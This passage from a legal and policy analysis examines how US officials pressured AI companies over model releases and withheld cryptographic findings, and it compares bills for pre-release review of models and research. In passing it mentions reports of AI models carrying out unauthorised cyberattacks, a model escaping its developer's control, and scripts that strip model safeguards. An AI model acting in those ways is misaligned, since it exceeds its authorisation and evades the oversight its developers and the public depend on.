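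Officials may still argue, criticise and make requests. The Court again distinguished persuasion from coercion in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, the head of New York's insurance and banking regulator, told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its breaches of insurance law if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously allowed the NRA's lawsuit to continue. Justice Sotomayor wrote that Vullo could enforce insurance law against real violations, but could not use that power to punish or suppress the NRA's advocacy.

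To tell a threat from a request, courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. In OpenAI's case, the evidence of power is strongest. Lutnick had just shown that he could make a company withdraw a model within hours, and even if his legal authority was weak, OpenAI could not count on a quick ruling to that effect. There is little evidence about the words used, because nobody has published what officials told the company and no report describes an explicit threat. A court could reasonably let a lawsuit proceed on these facts, but OpenAI would need emails or testimony to win.

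The government could also argue that access to a running model is not speech. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* bar officials from using threats to achieve what the First Amendment would not let them order, so if that argument succeeded, OpenAI would have no claim under those cases, however blunt the threat. Even if access is speech, the government could argue that it was worried about hacking and did not object to any opinion. That would distinguish the case from *Vullo*, though less clearly from *Bantam Books*, where the Court objected to the lack of safeguards as well as to the pressure.

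OpenAI could answer that officials had asked for more than their powers allowed. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic formally restricted only foreign users, while the GPT-5.6 preview also excluded nearly every American customer. If officials threatened an export order to get a domestic delay, the bargain would resemble the one the NRA accused Vullo of offering.

Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, also bears on how OpenAI might have understood the request. After Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic claims that the label was retaliation for protected speech. In *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), five groups supporting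 Anthropic point out that one official had described the company's public statements as "openly hostile".

This history would help OpenAI argue that any AI company had reason to fear refusing the administration. It would not prove a threat by itself, because the earlier dispute involved another department and was about military uses of a model, not its release date. Anthropic also has unusually direct evidence of motive, since officials explained their anger in public posts and a memorandum. Officials who want a quiet delay have less reason to leave such a record.

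### Who could prove the cause

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be for anyone but the company to challenge such a delay. Two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that none of them had standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. Justice Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had often begun doing so before officials contacted them. The plaintiffs had to connect a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's treatment of their own posts. Because they wanted an injunction, they also had to show that this was likely to happen again soon.

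OpenAI could prove causation much more easily, because it knows why it limited the release and has said that the government asked it to. A hospital that wanted GPT-5.6 in June could cite OpenAI's announcement, but it would also need to show that OpenAI would have given it access that month without the government's request. That would be harder, because OpenAI was already considering a staggered launch and the hospital might have had to wait anyway.

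Time would be a problem for both, because a company under federal pressure can usually ask a court only for an order to stop it, and the GPT-5.6 preview was over within weeks. Vullo was a state official, and a federal statute lets people sue state officials for damages over violations of constitutional rights. No equivalent statute covers federal officials, and the Supreme Court refused in 2022 to let people seek damages from them for First Amendment retaliation.

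### Weaknesses in deployed encryption

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies themselves promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and said that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

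The public first heard about the findings from the government. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. DT Next's *American tech giants release rare joint statement* quotes the NSA as explaining that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a separate statement the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency judged that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. The agencies did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

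Many people confused these findings with four papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Lattice cryptography relies on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and two of the American post-quantum standards use it. One of the papers describes an attack that would work only on keys far larger than anyone uses. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. The companies say the weaknesses they are withholding are unrelated to these papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

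Anthropic shared drafts of the lattice work with outside cryptographers and the government, then published the most important papers and proofs in full. Even that short delay led to alarming rumours. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes Elliot Glazer's complaint that everyone who kept the results secret for weeks had caused "unnecessary panic". The complaint is fair for results with no practical use against today's systems, but it does not settle what the companies should have done about weaknesses in encryption that people rely on now.

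### If a company had insisted on publishing

No legal order to withhold the cryptographic methods is publicly known, and neither the companies nor the agencies have mentioned one. This does not prove that none exists, since the government can sometimes keep an order secret. If Anthropic or OpenAI had decided to publish, officials would have had several laws to consider:

- The Invention Secrecy Act would have helped only if the company had applied for a patent.
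- Export controls already cover tools for breaking encryption and unpublished technology for developing them. They would no longer apply once the paper was public, but a letter like Lutnick's might have frightened the company into waiting.
- A criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 798, forbids publishing classified information about American or foreign codes. Justice White pointed to it in the Pentagon Papers case. It defines classified information as anything an agency has designated for restricted distribution on national security grounds, and does not expressly require the government to have produced it. Using it against a company's own mathematics would be a bold step, because the president's rules on classification cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls.
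- The government could have sued for an injunction, but no statute clearly authorises one against private research on cryptography. The company would have quoted the agencies' own view that the threat was not immediate. Officials could have replied that they formed that view while the methods were secret.

None of these would have given the government a reliable way to stop an ordinary research paper. As in the gag order cases, the government would have had more control over anything its own experts had told the company in confidence.

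The public evidence of coercion is weaker here than in the GPT-5.6 case. No report describes a threat, and the companies had good reasons to stay silent, since they use the same encryption to protect customers and their most valuable models. They also wrote that they had stressed to officials the need to move quickly. Lutnick's letter from June may still have influenced them, because each company knew what could happen if it surprised the government. But under *Murthy*, a cryptographer who sued to see the methods would have to prove that the companies would publish without government pressure, and all signs from them suggest that they would not.

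### Quick agreements and hidden rules

Agreeing on a delay has advantages over ordering one. The GPT-5.6 preview began two days after Altman spoke to Lutnick, while Philip Karn waited far longer for an answer about his diskette. The people deciding may also understand the danger better than Judge Warren could in the hydrogen bomb case. The AI companies could discuss their findings with an agency that has studied codes for decades, as cryptographers did under the voluntary review of 1981.

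The cryptography agreement also let the companies and the government warn the public without explaining the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI say they will move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a common encryption standard. A court injunction might have been as crude as the order that led the MIT students to cancel their talk.

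But it is hard to say when this wait should end. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. If one of the secret weaknesses would let them read those messages, publishing the method would expose the messages even after every system had changed. The method might have to stay secret until the messages no longer mattered, which could take decades. A weakness that only let someone forge digital signatures would be less of a problem, because most of the danger would pass once systems stopped accepting the old signatures. Outsiders do not know which kind the companies found.

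The secrecy also makes the official advice difficult to check. A group of more than 20 cryptographers that formed in late November asked AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent. Such details could help engineers choose replacements, and some might be safe to publish. Without these details, the public has to rely on two companies and a few agencies that agree with one another.

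The main concern with GPT-5.6 is who received the model first. A security firm among the 20 partners could use it to look for flaws in its customers' systems weeks before its competitors could. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told The Register that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies that had any conflict with the administration. No evidence has emerged that officials favoured their friends, but a rejected company would struggle to show favouritism without published criteria. It would also have no formal order to challenge in court.

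The NSA has a conflict of interest over the cryptographic findings, because a weakness that few others know about could help it spy. Its call for everyone to change systems quickly suggests it put defence first, at least in this case. Setting a publication date, as in responsible disclosure, would limit the temptation to extend the secrecy, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced one.

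## Pre-release review bills before Congress

The review President Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary, but several members of Congress want compulsory rules. Their proposals range from an NSA review before each major release to a power the government could use only with a judge's approval.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Bills from the outgoing Congress lapse in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each house to override him. With every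 member voting, that is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic Party would need Republican help.

### What the proposals would do

The American AI Security Act is the only one of the proposals known to include a fixed waiting period before release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November, and it went to two House committees, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Before first releasing a covered model, or re-releasing it after a substantial change, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would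 generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

The FRONTIER Act would not routinely require developers to wait before releasing a model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed it on 23 July with five co-sponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Developers would publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks before or when they deploy it (summary from Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). But the Secretary of Commerce could issue an "emergency order" suspending or restricting a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the bill with Obernolte, is now revising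 it and may go ahead without him. The changes reported so far would expand incident reporting, add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, and let states keep stricter laws.

Anthropic has privately shown lawmakers its own draft AI safety bill. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model and would bar other agencies from suspending one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

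Less is settled about the other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, begins with a promise of "commonsense regulations" for the most advanced AI development, which could mean anything from reporting duties to a licence. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that he had called for "protocols and monitors" in October. Neither phrase specifies whether approval would be required before release.

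Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the SAFE AI Act in a policy framework in July. According to Crowell & Moring, the proposal includes a process for testing and verifying models, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a ban on software meant to bypass AI safety controls. That process would not necessarily give the government power to block a release. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that would let the government stop the release of models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

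| Proposal | What triggers review | How long release waits | If the government is silent | Who goes to court | Open weights or papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | First release of a covered model, or a substantial change | 30 days, possibly 60, then until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release | Apparently the developer | Models, probably including open weights; not papers |
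| FRONTIER Act | An emergency finding by the Secretary of Commerce | No routine wait; an order can suspend release | Release goes ahead | Apparently the developer | Open weights, if a "frontier developer" releases them; not papers |
| Anthropic's draft | Evidence of an imminent risk of mass harm | No wait unless a judge orders one | Release goes ahead | The Commerce Department | Models; not papers |
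| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | The government judges an advanced model unsafe | Not settled | Not settled | The company | Models; open weights not settled |
| SAFE AI Act | Testing led by NIST | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Covers tools that bypass safety controls; papers unclear |
| MONITOR Act | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### When silence means yes

If releasing a model is speech, a court would look for the Freedman safeguards in a review system it found content-based and apply intermediate scrutiny to one it found content-neutral. In the content-neutral case, it would also ask for clear standards and a way to challenge a refusal, as the Supreme Court did with Chicago's park permits.

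The American AI Security Act's deadlines are a strength. If a company submitted a model on 1 March, the NSA would have to finish its review by 31 March, or by 30 April if it took the extension. If the NSA missed the deadline, the company could release the model. The bill therefore seems to avoid the open-ended referrals to the president in the encryption rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged. But its longest review, 60 days, would still exceed the 50 to 57 days in Chicago's film ordinance.

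The bill handles an unfavourable review less well. If the NSA recommends changes on day 29, the developer generally has to make them before release, and MeriTalk's account mentions no duty on the NSA to go to court. The wait could then last indefinitely, because the NSA might recommend safeguards that nobody can bypass, which Anthropic suspects no developer can build. Even a feasible repair might count as a substantial change and start another review. Congress could fix both problems by exempting NSA-requested changes from a new review and requiring the NSA to sue within the original 60 days if it still wanted to stop the release. Without such a provision, the bill would fail the third Freedman safeguard, which puts the burden of going to court on the government.

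Letting developers go ahead if the NSA misses its deadline protects them, but it makes the review depend on the agency's staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised the same problem with another framework, in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could release a model if CAISI ran late, so the institute warned that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. An overworked NSA could avoid missing the deadline by sending every developer the same cautious recommendations just before it. Courts would then find it hard to tell whether anyone had examined the model. Gottheimer himself says outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances, so they could not easily take over the work.

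If the MONITOR Act required approval but set no deadline for a decision, so that an unanswered request counted as a denial, it would have the defects that the Ninth Circuit panel found in the encryption rules. The SAFE AI Act would raise the same problem if its testing process became a condition of release.

### Asking a judge first

Anthropic's draft comes closest to meeting the Freedman safeguards because the government would have to go to court. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically assess each large developer and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a judge to suspend the model, but only if releasing or using it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion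 in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) interprets the draft as allowing only the Commerce Department to act, and only through the court. If Congress also made clear that this procedure replaced export controls, a Commerce Secretary could not shut down a model by letter, as Secretary Lutnick did with Fable 5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but the procedure would also protect its competitors.

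The draft's weakness is that it seems to give the department no time to go to court before a release. Suppose an evaluator finishes on Monday and reports a serious danger on Thursday, and the department needs a week to prepare its case. Nothing in the published accounts would stop the developer from releasing the model on Friday. A judge could still order the company to switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but an order would come too late if the developer had already posted the weights. A ten-day pause after a report of imminent risk would give the department time to act, and *Freedman* allows a brief hold that keeps things as they are until a judge can rule.

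The draft's threshold is also low compared with the standards judges and scholars have suggested for blocking publication. Volokh would reserve his exception for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths. The draft's billion-dollar loss need not injure anyone, and its word "foreseeable" is weaker than Justice Stewart's "surely". Baker Botts notes that the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused neither widespread deaths nor $1 billion in damage, so the department would have to rely on forecasts. Courts accept reasonable forecasts when they review a content-neutral law, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok*. They would be less willing to accept them if they thought the order banned speech because of its content.

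Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The Act gives the government more freedom because the Secretary of Commerce makes the finding and issues the order. A developer that disagreed would presumably have to sue, as it would have had to over Lutnick's letter. The Act's main improvement over that letter is express authority from Congress, which several justices looked for in the Pentagon Papers case.

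The Act's definition of an emergency is weak because it requires the risk to be present or close but allows the disaster to be years away. The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that might help someone build a weapon three years from now could present such a risk today. Stewart, by contrast, required the damage to be immediate. Reports of Anthropic's draft also describe an imminent risk, so it may have the same flaw. Either text could instead require evidence that the harm would probably occur before ordinary court proceedings could finish.

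Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed outside organisations would also assess whether the largest developers had reduced their risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If releasing a model is speech, developers would liken this test to the weighing of value against harm that the Supreme Court rejected in *United States v. Stevens*. The analogy is imperfect because *Stevens* concerned whether a whole category of speech loses its protection, but it would be much closer if the Secretary stopped a release because of a poor assessment.

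Under strict scrutiny, the government would also have to show that milder measures, such as blocking certain requests or limiting access to known customers, would not work. A court order against one demonstrably dangerous model might pass that test, but a 60-day review of every covered model would be harder to defend, since most of them might turn out to be harmless. Under intermediate scrutiny, the review might survive if the NSA could show that its tests normally take about 60 days. Whether the emergency powers survived would then depend mainly on the quality of the evidence and how quickly a developer could get a hearing.

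### If release is not speech

If releasing a model is not speech, all of these designs probably satisfy the First Amendment, because preventing cyberattacks or mass deaths is plainly a rational reason for a delay. Even a rule requiring approval with no deadline would probably satisfy it.

Other legal limits would remain. Mark and Scher argue that Congress must pass a new law, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency power of great economic or political importance. They consider due process a minor obstacle, but advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. They cite the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states, but their advice also applies under the Fifth Amendment, which contains the equivalent guarantee for federal law. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer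 could argue that it gains a right to release its model the day after the NSA misses its final deadline, and that officials cannot remove that right without a fair procedure.

They also worry that agencies write rules too slowly to keep up with AI. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires ordinary public notice and comment. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the first rules would be due on 28 August, and most developers would not need safety frameworks in place until March 2028. Developers could release new models every few months in the meantime.

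Delaying a company's internal use of a model raises fewer speech problems than delaying its release, even if release counts as speech. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using powerful new models to develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. During that time, the company could still publish papers and perhaps sell access to the model. It might argue that the rule restricted its research, but a laboratory is not addressing an audience when it uses one model to build another.

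### Computing power, company size or dangerous ability

How a law defines the models it covers affects how a court would treat it. The FRONTIER Act counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some duties depend on the size of the company. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

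All these figures help the government argue that its rule is neutral, but using company size carries a legal risk that using computing power does not. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink that fell on only a few of the largest newspapers. If releasing a model is speech, a developer could argue that a law aimed at a handful of companies singles them out in the same way. The government would answer that large companies train the most capable models, and that in *TikTok* the Court let Congress single out one platform for its particular features.

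The bigger problem with these triggers is that danger does not closely track size. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Officials would have to consider improvements in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware when setting the threshold, but those improvements are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the number of calculations a dangerous model needs. If a new training method needed a tenth of the computing for the same result, a model that now takes 2 × 10²⁶ calculations would take 2 × 10²⁵ and fall outside the law.

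The emergency power may not cover the laboratory that can strip a model's safeguards. Suppose the laboratory downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations and removes the safeguards with a few hours of extra training. The altered version still seems to be a frontier model, because the bill counts the original training as well as later changes. But the emergency power covers a "frontier developer", meaning an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model with that much computing. The laboratory could argue that someone else did the training. If a judge agreed, the Secretary could not stop it from posting the altered weights, which nobody could recall afterwards.

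A trigger based on dangerous abilities would cover more dangerous models and delay fewer harmless ones, which would help a law survive either level of scrutiny. But someone would have to test a model to know whether the law covers it, and a test for weapons instructions, unlike a test of hacking ability, depends on the content of the model's answers. The FRONTIER Act excludes information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, so officials would have to compare those answers with books and websites. That is sensible safety policy, but it makes it harder to argue that the law is content-neutral.

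Definitions based on ability can also be too broad. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to enter secured systems without permission. AP reports that current models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, so some may already meet this criterion. The pause would also have no definite end, because it would last until Congress created a federal safety agency.

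The safest design would probably combine the triggers, using a computing threshold to start a short hold and requiring evidence of a dangerous ability to extend it. The first stage would probably be neutral. The second would probably be neutral if the evidence concerned hacking, but this is less clear if it concerned weapons instructions. Other laws could cover smaller models, including altered copies of large ones.

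### Requiring review of research papers

The American AI Security Act, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft all regulate models and would not stop the laboratory from publishing its paper. Warner's proposed ban on software that bypasses safety controls comes closer, since it could cover the laboratory's script. The Second Circuit's DVD ruling in *Corley* would help the government defend such a ban, though Congress would need an exception for people who use the software to test their own models.

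Mark and Scher discuss more ambitious controls. Developers would need approval before training or releasing advanced models, and agencies could classify certain kinds of AI research, even from private laboratories. Researchers could publish classified findings only after the government declassified them. Mark and Scher draw on the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule for weapon designs as their model, comparing chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

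They call limits on open model release or paid access an administrative prior restraint, meaning a permit system with procedural safeguards, applied to a product that may not be speech at all. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, which instruct a machine. They call research classification a classic prior restraint, which forbids the publication of private speech. The First Amendment clearly protects academic papers and, they believe, probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss in a readable programming language. The government would therefore have to meet Justice Stewart's standard before it could classify such work.

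The distinction is useful, but it depends too much on what the government restricts. Congress could give a review of papers all the Freedman safeguards, and the Commerce Department could block a model indefinitely without any of them. The safeguards also would not be enough to make the review of papers constitutional, because the government would still have to show a court why it needed to silence protected speech. Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a version of the same study, carries a note that the analysis is "a starting point for future work" and that the subject lay outside the sponsoring team's expertise.

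Mark and Scher recommend that Congress keep research and model release under separate rules, give agencies clear authority, and specify what the law covers. They want developers to make the safety case for a model before development begins, so that officials do not have to rush to judge a finished product. For research, they offer no way around the demanding standard of proof. They say a classification law may depend on persuading a court that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, poses a direct and immediate threat.

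Stewart's standard will be hardest to meet for the research the bills' supporters most want to protect. A paper that makes training ten times cheaper might eventually let many more people build dangerous models, but they would still have to gather data, buy computing and train a model. The harm would come gradually and depend on the actions of many people. A working method for stripping safeguards fits the standard better because it could cause damage the same day. For models on company servers, though, the government might need to delay publication for only a few weeks while the safeguards are repaired, and a permanent classification system would be excessive.

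Supporters of research controls reasonably reply that laws based on computing power assume a powerful model needs a great deal of it, and published research keeps reducing the amount. If a government controls large models but allows every new method to circulate, its threshold may eventually cover few powerful models. Mark and Scher add that governments usually act after a disaster. The United States, for example, created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They fear that if an AI system becomes more capable than people, there may be no chance to correct the mistake afterwards.

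This is a serious reason to act early, but it does not show that suppressing a particular paper would prevent the disaster. Other groups, including some abroad, may publish the same method. If the danger would take several years to develop, a court could also ask why the government had not used that time to tighten controls on chips or models, which would burden research less.

Enforcement would be difficult too. Mark and Scher explain that officials often deal with leaks through workplace discipline, because a trial could expose more secrets. That works with government employees, who can lose their jobs or security clearances. An independent researcher has neither to lose, so the government would have to either prosecute her and risk the same exposure or do nothing.

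A duty to submit papers for a short review would be milder than classification, but the volume of papers would make it hard to administer. If researchers submitted 50,000 AI papers a year and each review took 30 days, about 4,100 papers would be under review at any time. Many papers would come out unread if they could be published whenever the government missed its deadline, but if they had to wait for approval, a shortage of reviewers would keep harmless work unpublished. Congress could reduce the number of reviews by limiting the duty to working methods for defeating the safeguards of models already in use. The law would then explicitly depend on a paper's content, and the government would have to justify even the 30-day wait under strict scrutiny.
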